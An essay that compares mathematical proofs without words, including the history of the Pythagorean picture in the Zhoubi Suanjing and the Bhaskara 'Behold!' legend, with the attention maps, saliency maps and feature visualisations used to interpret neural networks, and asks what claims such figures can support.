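# Pictures That Look Like Explanations: Proofs Without Words and the Figures Used to Interpret Neural Networks

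## Background: what proofs, diagrams and interpretability figures claim

Mathematicians sometimes use a picture to persuade readers that a theorem is true. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what neural networks compute, use pictures to persuade readers that they know why a network gave a particular answer. Both kinds of picture can convince a viewer in seconds, and often come with very little text that a sceptic could check. It is less clear how far the similarity goes beyond that, because the Pythagorean theorem covers every right triangle, while a claim about a network concerns one network and its behaviour.

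A well-known picture for the Pythagorean theorem shows four copies of a right triangle, with short sides a and b and long side c, in the corners of a square frame of side a + b. The uncovered part of the frame is a tilted square of side c. The triangles can be rearranged inside the frame so that the uncovered part consists of two smaller squares, one of side a and one of side b. The triangles cover the same area in both arrangements, so the uncovered areas must match, and a² + b² = c². *On Proofs Without Words* (Miller, 2012) credits a picture of this kind to the ancient Chinese text Zhoubi Suanjing and remarks that it would be hard to call it unconvincing.

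*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a network that recognises objects in photographs. Someone gives it a picture of a cat and computes a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows a score for each part of the photograph. The heatmap highlights the cat's ears, and the viewer concludes that the ears mattered most to the answer "cat".

A reader who doubts the triangle picture can check it with geometry. For instance, the tilted shape has square corners because the two acute angles of a right triangle add up to 90 degrees, which leaves 90 for each corner. Doubts about the heatmap are harder to resolve, since "the ears mattered" could mean several different things and the colours don't show which is correct.

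### Proof and checkable content

Textbooks disagree somewhat about what a proof is. Most of the definitions collected in *Proofs Without Words and Beyond* (Doyle, Kutler and colleagues, 2014) describe a series of statements, each resting on an axiom (a starting assumption) or a theorem already proved. A couple ask instead for enough detail to convince the intended audience. On the stricter view, a proof should remove rational doubt, which is different from a particular reader's unease.

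A formal proof meets the strict standard completely. Its author fixes a language, a list of axioms and a set of rules in advance, and every line must follow from earlier lines by one of the rules, so a computer can check it without understanding the subject. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics* (2015) points out that a formal derivation proves nothing until someone supplies an interpretation of the symbols and a reason to trust the rules under that interpretation. Ordinary written proofs skip steps and rely on a trained reader to fill them in.

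An argument or a figure has *checkable content* when it comes with a stated claim and with rules or a test that someone else could use to find that claim false. This looser requirement covers formal proofs, ordinary proofs and empirical claims.

A picture can be checkable and still be wrong. Doyle and colleagues discuss an old joke proof that 64 = 65. An 8-by-8 square is cut into two triangles and two four-sided pieces, which seem to fit together as a 5-by-13 rectangle. But the slanted edges have slopes of 0.375 on one kind of piece and 0.4 on the other, so they do not line up. This leaves a gap of area 1 inside the rectangle, too thin to notice. Anyone with a pencil can find the error, because "64 = 65" is a definite claim and slopes are easy to compute.

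### Diagrams and visual proofs

Doyle and colleagues use *diagram* for a figure that illustrates a point the author has made in words. A *visual proof* makes the point itself, with little or no explanatory text. The same drawing can be either. The Pythagorean picture was a diagram in the Zhoubi Suanjing, where text accompanied it, and became a visual proof when a mathematics magazine printed it without text in 1975.

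The text had mainly supplied order. Sentences come one after another, so a writer can show what follows from what, while a picture presents everything at once. Viviani's theorem is an example. The distances from any point inside an equilateral triangle to the three sides add up to the triangle's height. The usual written proof joins the point to the corners, which gives three small triangles. If the side is s, the height h and the three distances p₁, p₂ and p₃, then comparing areas gives ½sh = ½sp₁ + ½sp₂ + ½sp₃, and cancelling ½s gives the result. The reader knows exactly which earlier fact this proof depends on, the formula for the area of a triangle. One published picture of the theorem doesn't make clear which fact its proof depends on, and Doyle and colleagues think it encodes a different proof, in which the area formula plays no major part. They looked at more than 80 published proofs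 without words and judged that few expressed one particular deduction. Their impression, which they did not measure, was that this shortcoming was unrelated to how convincing they found the pictures.

A picture alone also doesn't specify which cases it covers, since it has to show a particular triangle or number of dots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats unwarranted generalisation as the main danger of reasoning with diagrams, because the reader may unknowingly rely on a feature that the drawn case has and other cases lack. In Miller's example from calculus, the standard picture for integration by parts, a rule for integrating products, shows two increasing functions. Miller drew a second picture for the case where one function increases and the other decreases. A function that rises and then falls fits neither picture as it stands.

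Opinions differ on whether such pictures count as proofs. The philosopher James Robert Brown holds that a picture can sometimes be a proof by itself, while Neil Tennant holds that a diagram has no proper place in a proof. Roger Nelsen, who edited the best-known collections of proofs without words, wrote in the first one that these pictures "are not really proofs".

### What a network computes

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through a series of layers, and produces scores, perhaps one for each category of object. The layers consist of *units*. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple function, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The number it produces for a given input is its *activation*. During training, a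 program adjusts the weights over many examples so that the scores are right more often. Nobody picks the weights by hand, so anyone who wants to know how the network arrives at its answers has to find out afterwards.

The three figures that follow are attempts to do that. Each of them plots or displays the result of a definite calculation.

### Attention maps

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, the network design on which modern language models build. In a Transformer every position in a text (roughly, every word) has three vectors, that is, three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the model compares its query with the key of every position it may draw on, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing. It divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key. A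 function named softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

z = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value vector at position i and αᵢ is the weight on it. An *attention map* is a picture of the α's, usually a grid with one row per position the model updates. Some of its pattern comes from the model's design rather than anything it learned. Models that generate text from left to right give zero weight to every position after the one being updated, so nearly half of the grid is blank whatever the sentence.

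Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability as a side benefit. The part of their model that reads the input has six layers, each running eight copies of the calculation, or "heads", so a single sentence produces 48 maps. They printed some examples in an appendix and wrote that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks".

The map leaves out the v's, the vectors that the weights multiply. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) distinguishes the weights, which determine how much each position contributes, from the output vector, which holds the combined information. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) notes that a position's contribution also depends on the length of its v. In a made-up example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5.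 The second position contributes over five times as much, but the map shows the first as dark and the second as almost blank.

### Saliency maps

The heatmap over the cat is a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out a simple version for image classifiers and explained why one might read it as importance. Suppose the score for "cat" were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The size of each weight would then measure how strongly that pixel moves the score. The score of a real network is nothing like a plain sum, but very close to any one photograph a plain sum approximates it, and the weights in that approximation are the derivatives of the score. The saliency of pixel k is therefore

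Mₖ = |∂S/∂xₖ|

with the derivative taken at the photograph in question. (In a colour image each pixel has three values, and Simonyan and colleagues use the largest of the three derivatives.) One backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses, yields the whole map.

The map shows which pixels would move the score most if changed very slightly. A viewer of the cat heatmap usually wants to know something else, such as whether the network would still have answered "cat" with the ears covered. The answers can differ even for the plain weighted sum, where a pixel whose value is zero adds nothing to the score but still shows up bright if its weight is large.

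Simonyan and colleagues made one testable claim about their maps, that bright pixels tend to lie on the object. They turned the maps into boxes around objects and entered a 2013 contest in locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had learned only from category labels, not object positions. This result is fair evidence that the maps carry information about where objects are, but much weaker evidence about which pixels led the network to its answer.

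### Feature visualisation

An attention map or a saliency map belongs to one input. A *feature visualisation* is supposed to characterise a unit in general. A program starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to raise the unit's activation, alters the image a little in that direction, and repeats. The result is an image x* that solves, at least approximately,

x* = arg maxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

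where a(x) is the activation of the unit on image x. R(x), the regulariser, is a penalty on unwanted images, and λ sets its strength. Simonyan and colleagues used the score of a whole category in place of a single unit's activation, and for R they took the sum of the squared pixel values.

The regulariser strongly affects what the viewer sees. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), optimising without one produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but resemble nothing recognisable. Researchers have tried regularising by blurring the image at each step, shifting or rotating it at random, or restricting the search to images that a second model rates as realistic. The last method produces the pictures that look most like photographs, but nobody can be sure which parts came from the network under study and which from the second model.

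The article also describes how the interpretation of one unit changed. The first optimised image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, so one might think the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Optimising for several dissimilar images then produced some without eyes, which made fur texture the better guess. Photographs that activate the unit broadly supported this guess, including one of a spoon whose surface resembled dog fur. By then the figure could be checked, because there was a stated guess about the unit and photographs that could have contradicted it.

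### From the computed quantity to the further claim

Anyone who has the weights, the input and the settings can recompute the numbers in these figures, so in that respect an attention map is more reliable than a hand-drawn triangle. The claim that a reader adds, such as "the model decided because of this region", is open to doubt, because the researcher may have measured a different quantity from the one the claim is about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch as one of four ways in which explanations of networks go wrong.

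Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the gap with a ladder borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is for claims about association (A tends to occur with B), the middle rung is for claims about intervention (changing A changes B), and the top rung is for counterfactual claims (on this input, B would have been different had A been different). Attention weights give evidence only for claims on the lowest rung. Joshi and colleagues place sentences of the form "this head performs X" on the top rung, and the remark by Vaswani and colleagues about heads and their tasks has that form.

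They also tried to count how often this happens. Of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. This estimate is uncertain because language models did the labelling, and when the main one relabelled the same claims through an automated procedure, its rate fell from 53.5% to 41.9%. Verbs like "encodes" may also be just professional habit. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the rate as evidence that the underlying findings are untrustworthy. It is better evidence about how readers could be misled.

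### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between the *faithfulness* and the *plausibility* of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. Their example is a judge who relies on a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with it.

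An explanation can be useful without being at all faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that puts a heatmap over text. The heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and reject the silly ones, and they make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had no bearing on any of the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness altogether. People could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model only if they already understood the model.

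A picture in mathematics can also be plausible and wrong, as the 64 = 65 picture is, but a mathematician can set it aside and work from the definitions of area and slope. Researchers have no agreed definition of "the reason for the answer" for a network, so they have to choose a substitute that they can test.

### Three questions to put to a figure

Someone who shows the cat heatmap might be claiming that the derivative of the score is largest at the ears, that covering the ears would change the answer, or that the network recognises cats in general by their ears. The Pythagorean picture is normally printed beside its theorem, but a heatmap is often shown without a stated claim, and the viewer makes one up after seeing the colours.

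A reader may infer only the claim about derivatives from the saliency map itself. The other two claims need further evidence, and there are mathematical limits on how much anyone can infer from such a map, even when it is calculated correctly. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that a striking graphic can produce "a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it represents its subject faithfully.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks that interpretability methods produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One way to do this, described by Jacovi and Goldberg, is to treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter more than others. A tester can then erase the highest-scoring parts and see whether the output changes, or erase the lowest-scoring parts and see whether it stays the same. Another check is to run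 the method on a network with random weights, where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper runs a similar test on a language model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews, and still finds apparent traces of whether a review was positive.

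One right triangle with a² + b² ≠ c² would disprove the Pythagorean theorem. A single failure is weaker evidence against an explanation of a neural network. The explanation simplifies the network, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find some input where it doesn't match the network. They would rather researchers measured how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs, than collected counterexamples to show that it is not faithful everywhere.

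## The historical record: the Zhoubi Suanjing diagram and the modern proof without words

The Zhoubi Suanjing, the Chinese source for the Pythagorean picture, is a book on astronomy and mathematics from roughly two thousand years ago. It opens with the Duke of Zhou asking a learned official, Shang Gao, where numbers come from, given that nobody can climb to the heavens or measure the earth with a foot-rule. Part of Shang Gao's answer concerns a right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. This passage has a separate history from the drawing that popular accounts often put beside it, and historians still argue about which figure the passage describes. Those accounts often call the passage and drawing together one of the earliest proofs of the Pythagorean theorem.

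### The 3-4-5 triangle, worked two ways

Four right triangles with short sides 3 and 4 fit into the corners of a 7-by-7 square, with a 3 and a 4 along each edge. Their longest sides enclose a tilted square. The large square has area 49 and each triangle has area 6, so the tilted square has area 49 − (4 × 6) = 25 and side 5.

Futility Closet's *Tilt* (2021) shows the same figure as four 3-by-4 rectangles around a unit square, with one diagonal in each rectangle. Half of each rectangle lies inside the tilted square, which gives another way to calculate the tilted square's area. The four halves total 24 and the unit square adds 1, making 25. Heath went through both calculations in *The Thirteen Books of Euclid's Elements* (1925). He thought that people who had already noticed the right angle in a 3-4-5 triangle might naturally have tried to prove the rule by counting small squares in this way.

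For short sides a and b, with b the longer, the calculations become

c² = (a + b)² − 2ab

c² = 2ab + (b − a)²

and multiplying out either one gives a² + b².

A sceptic could still object that the tilted figure may not be a square, since a rhombus also has four equal sides. *Sanskrit versus Greek ‘Proofs’* (Smadja, 2015) reports that Krishna, who wrote a commentary on an Indian version of the figure around 1600, dealt with this objection by pointing out that the same four triangles form a rhombus if all their right angles meet at the centre. With 3-4-5 triangles, this rhombus has sides of 5 and diagonals of 6 and 8, so its area is 24, not the 25 that squaring the side would give.

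The missing step is to show that the tilted figure is a square. Its corners lie on the edges of the 7-by-7 square, each 3 units past a corner of that square, going round in one direction. Its sides cut off four right triangles with legs of 3 and 4. These triangles are identical, so the tilted figure has equal sides. Its corners are right angles because the two acute angles beside each one add up to 90 degrees.

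This argument works for any a and b, since only the arithmetic depends on the numbers 3 and 4, but counting small squares does not always work. If both short sides are 1, the large square has area 4 and the triangles cover 2, so the longest side is √2. No grid, however fine, fits both 1 and √2 exactly, so the reader has to rely on the formula for the area of a triangle.

### The layers of the book

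Estimates of the text's age range from about 1100 BCE to 200 CE, but several historians favour the later part of that range. *The Chinese Version of the Pythagorean Theorem* (Koslow, 2018) gives the third century BCE as probable but calls the dating problematic. *Mathematical Treasures* (Swetz and Katz, 2011) gives about 100 BCE, and *Geometrical Figures and Generality in Ancient China and Beyond* (Chemla, 2005) gives the first century BCE or CE.

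In the third century CE Zhao Shuang wrote a commentary on the older text, and later copies contain both. Readers could tell them apart because the main text was in large characters and the commentary in small ones, as Chemla (2009) explains in a correction to the same article. Scholars now work from a few old editions, including ones printed in 1213 and 1603. They still disagree about some of the characters and where to put the punctuation.

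According to Swetz and Katz, someone later added diagrams to the original text of the Zhoubi Suanjing to try to illustrate a proof by cutting up and rearranging areas. They reproduce pages from the 1603 printing with three of these diagrams. The best known, the "hypotenuse diagram", illustrates the 3-4-5 case. The other two show squares of side 3 and side 4, each fitted into a square of side 5. By their dating, the text is about 1,700 years older than the 1603 pages, though the diagrams may be copies of older ones.

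It is therefore risky to use a later diagram as evidence of what the first readers saw. Chemla argues that Chinese mathematicians changed the kind of figure they used between about the beginning of the Common Era and the third century. On her interpretation, the argument in the old text relies on one type of drawing, while Zhao Shuang and his contemporary Liu Hui relied on a completely different and more general type. She suggests that they wanted figures that could support more than one result. Liu Hui, for instance, described how several procedures follow from a single rearrangement of one figure.

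Chemla finds the same figure in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, where Socrates leads a slave to discover how to double the area of a square. It is the a = b case of the Pythagorean picture, with a tilted square of area 2a² inside a large square of area 4a². In the ninth century the mathematician Thabit ibn Qurra wrote a letter about extending the reasoning in the *Meno* to other cases, including the Pythagorean theorem. Doyle and colleagues note that Socrates' last sketch would pass today as a visual proof. They doubt that Plato meant it as one, because Socrates first spends several pages checking what the slave understands.

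Every copy of the Zhoubi Suanjing that has a figure also includes the written explanation, so the figure did not appear without words. It is uncertain whether the original passage had a figure.

### How the wrong diagram got into Needham's book

In 1959 the historian Joseph Needham, working with Wang Ling, published the third volume of *Science and Civilisation in China*, which contained a new translation of the 3-4-5 passage. Needham wanted to show that Chinese geometry had not always been purely empirical, and he regarded the passage as a real proof.

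In the translation, Shang Gao describes a process he calls "piling up the rectangles". He cuts a 3-by-4 rectangle along its diagonal, draws a square on the diagonal, and surrounds that square with half-rectangles to form a larger square plate. The four outer half-rectangles make two whole ones, with a total area of 24. Subtracting this from the plate's area of 49 leaves 25, the area of the square on the diagonal. The drawing printed with the translation is a traditional one from a later period, and it shows a prominent 3-4-5 triangle but not these steps.

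Koslow, who had made the translation, explained the mismatch almost sixty years later. He had come from America to King's College, Cambridge, to write a thesis in the philosophy of science, and was also studying Chinese. Needham gave him the printer's proofs of the volume. Koslow found problems with the existing translation, wrote his own, and drew a diagram to go with it. Needham told him to discuss it with Wang. After the two had spent much of an afternoon on it, Wang told Needham, "His translation is better than ours." Needham crossed out the old version, typed the new one on a slip of paper, pasted it into the proofs, and added a footnote crediting Koslow.

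He could not afford to change the diagram as well. Cambridge University Press would have charged him for the drawing, and too little was left of the Bollingen Foundation grant that paid for such changes. None of the three men liked the compromise, but Koslow assumed that readers could easily reconstruct the right figure from the words.

The translation and the unsuitable diagram continued to appear together in a 1977 book by Frank Swetz and T. I. Kao, a 1983 book by B. L. van der Waerden, and a 1984 article by Lam Lay-Yong and Shen Kangsheng. Readers who compared the two could conclude that the translation was wrong or that the Chinese text made no sense. Some historians suspected Needham of reading a later commentator's diagram back into the old text. Koslow finds this suspicion understandable but attributes the mismatch to the price of a drawing.

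His account relies on his memory of private conversations, and Needham and Wang have both died. But the mismatch between the words and the picture is visible in the 1959 volume, and his explanation for it is plausible.

### Does the passage contain a proof?

The diagram Koslow wanted to print is a conjecture, as he says, because no known copy of the text contains it. Like most commentators, he assumes that a diagram once accompanied the passage and is now lost, but he allows that a teacher may have explained the passage aloud, or that the book may have come with a mechanical device.

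Christopher Cullen, who translated the whole book into English, does not think the passage contains a proof. He objected that Needham's version was "made comprehensible by rewriting it with major additions". Koslow responded by removing most of the words in parentheses and argued that the proof is still evident if the reader has the right diagram.

This response is weaker than it looks because the translators supplied the numbers for the subtraction on which the proof depends. The shortened translation keeps the phrase "two rectangles of area 24", but the Chinese passage, which Koslow prints in a footnote, gives the lengths 3, 4 and 5 and the total 25, and neither 24 nor 49. The translators also had to read the word *chang* as "remainder", which Koslow admits is a bit unusual, although the word can mean a surplus in some phrases.

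The opening of the passage is also a problem, because it states that the diagonal will be 5, which is what a proof would have to establish. Some translators begin this sentence with "therefore", as if the result already followed from something. Koslow agrees that this would ruin any proof if taken literally, but reads the sentence as a statement of what Shang Gao is about to show.

Chemla and another historian, Qu Anjing, find different proofs in the passage. Qu starts from a different figure than Koslow, a 7-by-7 square divided into a square of side 3, a square of side 4 and two 3-by-4 rectangles, but ends with the same one. Some scholars agree that the procedure involves rotating pieces, but they disagree about the shape of the pieces. The procedure's name, *ji ju*, means piling up *ju*. This doesn't settle the shape, because scholars have taken a *ju* to be a rectangle, a square, or (in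 Cullen's reading) the L-shaped tool that carpenters use to draw right angles.

The starting point makes a mathematical difference. The calculation 49 − 24 = 25 gives the area of the tilted square without using 3² + 4². Reaching the theorem in its usual form takes one more step, which is to move the triangles so that they form two rectangles in opposite corners of the large square, leaving a square of side 3 and a square of side 4 uncovered. Qu's version has those squares from the start. Koslow believes that ancient Chinese mathematicians would have had no difficulty with the rearrangement, but he acknowledges that the Zhoubi Suanjing doesn't contain it.

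The passage also deals with only one triangle. A second example, such as the triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13, where 17² − 120 = 169, would have been some evidence that the writer had a general rule in mind, but none survives. Koslow nevertheless credits the text with a proof covering all right triangles with whole-number sides, because the same steps work for each of them. That seems generous, since the steps would work just as well for sides of any length, and he doesn't credit the writer with knowing that.

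Koslow thinks it is hopeless to settle the question by asking whether the argument met the standards of its own time. Very few arguments survive that the writers accepted as proofs, and a historian would need to know which arguments counted as proofs before working out the standards from them. He makes the more modest claim that the passage gives an argument for a definite conclusion. He also suggests reading it as a solution to the problem of finding a rectangle's diagonal from its sides. This second description is easier to defend because it doesn't require the writer to have had every right triangle in mind.

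Doyle and colleagues found that it is often unclear which deduction a picture printed without text stands for. The Zhoubi passage has the opposite problem, because specialists have only the words and have reconstructed several different pictures from them.

### The one-word proof

Many popular accounts say that Bhaskara, an Indian mathematician born in 1114, drew the figure and wrote a single word beside it, "Behold!". Su's *Behold! the Pythagorean Theorem* repeats the story and places it in Bhaskara's book *Lilavati*, next to a figure with triangles in the corners of a large square. Futility Closet quotes a 2007 book by Nathalie Sinclair that presents the Chinese diagram and Bhaskara's as the same.

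Smadja traces the story to an English translation that Henry Thomas Colebrooke published in 1817. Colebrooke printed the word "See" before a figure in Bhaskara's algebra book, the *Bijaganita*, as he did before most of the other figures in the text. The Sanskrit word, *darshana*, refers to an illustration, and the historian Kim Plofker translates the longer phrase here as "Observation of the figure". The phrase seems to have worked much like "see figure" in a modern textbook.

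In 1837 the French geometer Michel Chasles reported that Bhaskara drew the triangles and said "voyez" ("see"). In 1874 the German mathematician Hermann Hankel added that Bhaskara wrote this "without any further word", and contrasted the Indian "See!" with the Greek habit of ending a proof with "Which was to be demonstrated". Heath repeated the story in 1925, but Plofker calls it a "widespread legend".

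The story gets several details wrong. In the *Lilavati*, Bhaskara states the rule for finding the longest side without proof. The figure in the *Bijaganita* has its four triangles facing inwards around a small central square, so it matches the calculation 24 + 1 = 25. It isn't wordless either, because the next stanza gives the algebra, which in modern notation is 2ab + (b − a)² = a² + b². Krishna's commentary has four drawings that show how to assemble the figure, and a further series that shows the pieces rearranged into the squares on the two short sides. Colebrooke printed only the fourth assembly drawing, with a summary of Krishna's explanation in a footnote.

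Indian teachers also drew figures on the ground or on a slab and explained them aloud. Manuscripts preserve only a few of these drawings, and nobody can now tell how much the teachers said about them.

The legend has some basis. The anonymous blog post *Papers that debunk common myths in the history of mathematics* (2007) quotes a translation of Bhaskara's verse in which seeing the figure is sufficient once someone has set out its parts, though the translator added the words "it is sufficient". Smadja concludes that Colebrooke's layout was partly his own creation but faithful to the Sanskrit sources, because inspecting the figure was meant to convince readers. On this view, Bhaskara did expect readers to learn something by looking, but the claim that he gave them nothing else is invented.

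### Page fillers

The modern proof without words started as a light-hearted feature. In October 1973 the columnist Martin Gardner wrote in *Scientific American* about "look-see" diagrams. Nelsen's *Proofs Without Words* quotes him as saying that such a picture could supplement a dull proof and let the reader almost see the truth of a theorem "at a glance".

In September 1975, Rufus Isaacs published two figures under the title "Two Mathematical Papers Without Words" at the end of a longer article in *Mathematics Magazine*. He didn't present either figure as a proof. One was the Pythagorean picture. The other showed a device for dividing an angle into three equal parts, which is impossible in general with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Doyle and colleagues trace this device to a proposal from 1875.

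Most reader comments on that issue concerned Isaacs's two figures. In January 1976 the magazine printed a letter in which he said he had only wanted to stress "the rare and secluded pleasure" of grasping a mathematical truth by eye. The new editors, J. Arthur Seebach and Lynn Arthur Steen, asked readers for more figures, both for Isaacs's reasons and because they needed attractive pictures to fill the space at the ends of articles. Isaacs had called his figures "papers", but the editors asked for "proofs without words", and later figures appeared under the heading "Proof Without Words".

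The magazine printed one or two proofs without words a year at first, and five or six a year by 1987. In June of that year, after several unsuccessful attempts, Roger Nelsen had one accepted that compared four kinds of average. The editors later asked him to review other people's submissions. He kept the ones he received and eventually had enough for a collection, which came out in 1993. A second volume followed in 2000. For much of the 1980s, *The College Mathematics Journal* also invited proofs without words, listing them with mathematical poetry and quotations.

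The people who ran the feature made fairly modest claims for it. For Nelsen, the pictures help a viewer see why a statement may be true and how one might begin to prove it. Steen, looking back, valued them as an aid to memory, because students often misremember the steps of a written proof. Nelsen's second collection was less definite than his first. There he wrote only that "some argue" that the pictures are not really proofs, and then quoted James Robert Brown's defence of pictures as proofs. (That argument depends on whether diagrams can follow rules as strict as those for written proofs.)

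Nelsen also wrote that his first collection included modern versions of proofs without words from ancient China, classical Greece and twelfth-century India. This applies the magazine's label to figures that came with explanations in China and India, and it makes the genre look much older than it is. People have long used pictures to argue for theorems, but deliberately publishing one without its explanation, for readers who already know the theorem, seems to be mainly a habit of the last fifty years.

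### A model for machine learning

The Pythagorean picture has since reached people who study neural networks. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, object that many explanations of machine-learning models are only "quasi-explanations", meaning that they contain terms foreign to the field where people will use the model. If a doctor asks why a program made a diagnosis and is told about distances, weights and hidden layers, that is a quasi-explanation, even if a data scientist would find it informative.

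One of their examples is a model that sorts objects into two classes by multiplying each object's length and weight by separate numbers and adding the results. The size of each multiplier depends on the unit of measurement, so the larger one doesn't necessarily belong to the more important measurement, although people often read it that way. Recording the lengths in metres instead of decimetres makes the multiplier for length ten times as large, and it may then exceed the multiplier for weight, even though the objects and the model's answers haven't changed.

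They make a similar complaint about heatmaps. A network labels a photograph "boat", and the heatmap highlights a group of pixels that a person recognises as the mast. The concept of a mast comes from the person, not the heatmap. Similarly, a radiologist who can't connect the highlighted pixels with a tumour has no explanation, even if told that the program found them by tracing derivatives backwards through the network.

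Kovalerchuk and colleagues present the Pythagorean picture as a contrast, and their caption calls it an "actual explanation" in visual form. They write that the Chinese and Indians knew this visual proof in 600 BCE, before the Greeks, and that the only word accompanying the picture was "see".

The record gives little support to either statement. Some estimates date the Zhoubi text to before 600 BCE, but Koslow, Swetz and Katz, and Chemla all favour the third century BCE or later, and the surviving drawings are later additions. The early date is more reasonable for Indian knowledge of the theorem itself, though knowing the theorem does not imply having this picture of it. Smadja describes Sanskrit manuals for building brick altars with pegs and cords. Albert Bürk dated these manuals to the fifth or fourth century BCE and argued that the knowledge in them went back to the eighth century or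 earlier.

The story of a proof presented with the single word "Behold!" is about Bhaskara, who lived in the 12th century CE and used a different arrangement of the triangles. The Chinese figure in the Zhoubi Suanjing came with a paragraph of instructions. Kovalerchuk and colleagues add a line of algebra to turn the picture into what they call a complete analytical proof.

These mistakes don't affect the useful definition of a quasi-explanation, but they make the picture look more self-sufficient than it has usually been. Anyone who uses the picture as a standard for heatmaps should compare a heatmap with the picture and its explanation together.

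A more serious problem with the comparison is that misleading pictures can also pass the test of vocabulary. The Pythagorean picture passes because lengths and areas are the ordinary terms of geometry, but the false picture in which 64 equals 65 passes for the same reason. A heatmap could pass and still mislead everyone if a radiologist recognised the highlighted region as a tumour but the network had based its answer on something else in the scan. Before calling a model "explained", Kovalerchuk and colleagues also require an expert to accept it because it is accurate and agrees with what the field already knows. That requirement checks the model against medical knowledge, but leaves open whether the heatmap matches the model.

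They discuss that question separately, as "soundness". They say explanations in healthcare need to match how the model works, while a program that reads clean laser-printed text can do without this if it is accurate enough. The Pythagorean picture is little help in judging whether a heatmap is sound. The picture and the written proof are about the same triangle, whose properties follow from its definition, but someone has to test a network to find out whether a heatmap matches it.

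## The formal study of diagrams: when a picture can be checked

In the false picture in which 64 equals 65, the gap lies along the diagonal of the 5-by-13 rectangle. If the diagonal runs from (0, 0) to (13, 5) on graph paper, the slanted edge of the pieces below it bends at (8, 3), and the slanted edge of the pieces above it bends at (5, 2). The gap between the two edges is a parallelogram of area (8 × 2) − (5 × 3) = 1. It is at most an eighth of a unit high, so a thick pencil line covers it.

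The trick works for other sizes too. The numbers 5, 8 and 13 belong to the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The square of any number in the sequence differs by 1 from the product of its neighbours. With 8, 13 and 21, a square of area 169 seems to become a rectangle of area 168. This time the pieces overlap slightly, and the error is even harder to see.

An old false proof that every triangle has two equal sides goes wrong in another way. In a triangle ABC, the bisector of angle A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC at a point O. The perpendiculars from O to AB and AC meet them at F and E.

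- The right triangles AFO and AEO have the same angles and share the side AO, so AF = AE and OF = OE.
- O is equally far from B and C, so the right triangles OFB and OEC also match, and FB = EC.
- Adding the pieces gives AF + FB = AE + EC, so AB = AC.

All the equalities in the first two steps are correct. The error is in the usual drawing, which puts O inside the triangle. When AB and AC differ, O lies outside the triangle, on the far side of BC, and one of the points F and E lies beyond the end of its side. If AB is 8 and AC is 6, for example, F is on AB at a distance of 7 from A, while E is 1 unit past C. So AB is 7 + 1 and AC is 7 − 1, but the last step adds the 1 for both sides. A carefully drawn figure would have revealed this mistake, although careful drawing does little to expose the error in the missing square puzzle.

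Mistakes like these gave mathematicians a reason to keep figures out of proofs. Russell (1902), in *The Teaching of Euclid*, wrote that a valid proof "retains its demonstrative force when no figure is drawn", and that many of Euclid's early proofs fail this test. The first to fail is the first proposition of the *Elements*, which constructs an equilateral triangle on a line AB. Euclid draws a circle around A that passes through B, and a circle around B that passes through A. He takes a point C where the circles cross and joins it to A and B. None of his stated assumptions guarantees that the circles cross, so the reader has to rely on the figure for that step.

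### Exact and co-exact properties

Yet people used Euclid's proofs for two thousand years without much disagreement about which steps were allowed. The philosopher Kenneth Manders offered an explanation in a paper that circulated from the 1990s and came out in 2008. He divided the properties of a diagram into two kinds. *Co-exact* properties, such as two lines crossing, a point lying between two others, or one region containing another, survive small distortions. *Exact* properties, such as two lengths being equal or a line being straight, disappear under almost any distortion. Manders observed that Euclid takes only co-exact information from a figure and argues for exact claims in the text.

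The first proposition fits this pattern. Two wobbly, hand-drawn circles of roughly the right size still cross, so Euclid reads the crossing from the figure. But he argues for the equality of the three sides instead of reading it from the figure. AC equals AB because both are radii of one circle, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the other, so AC and BC are also equal.

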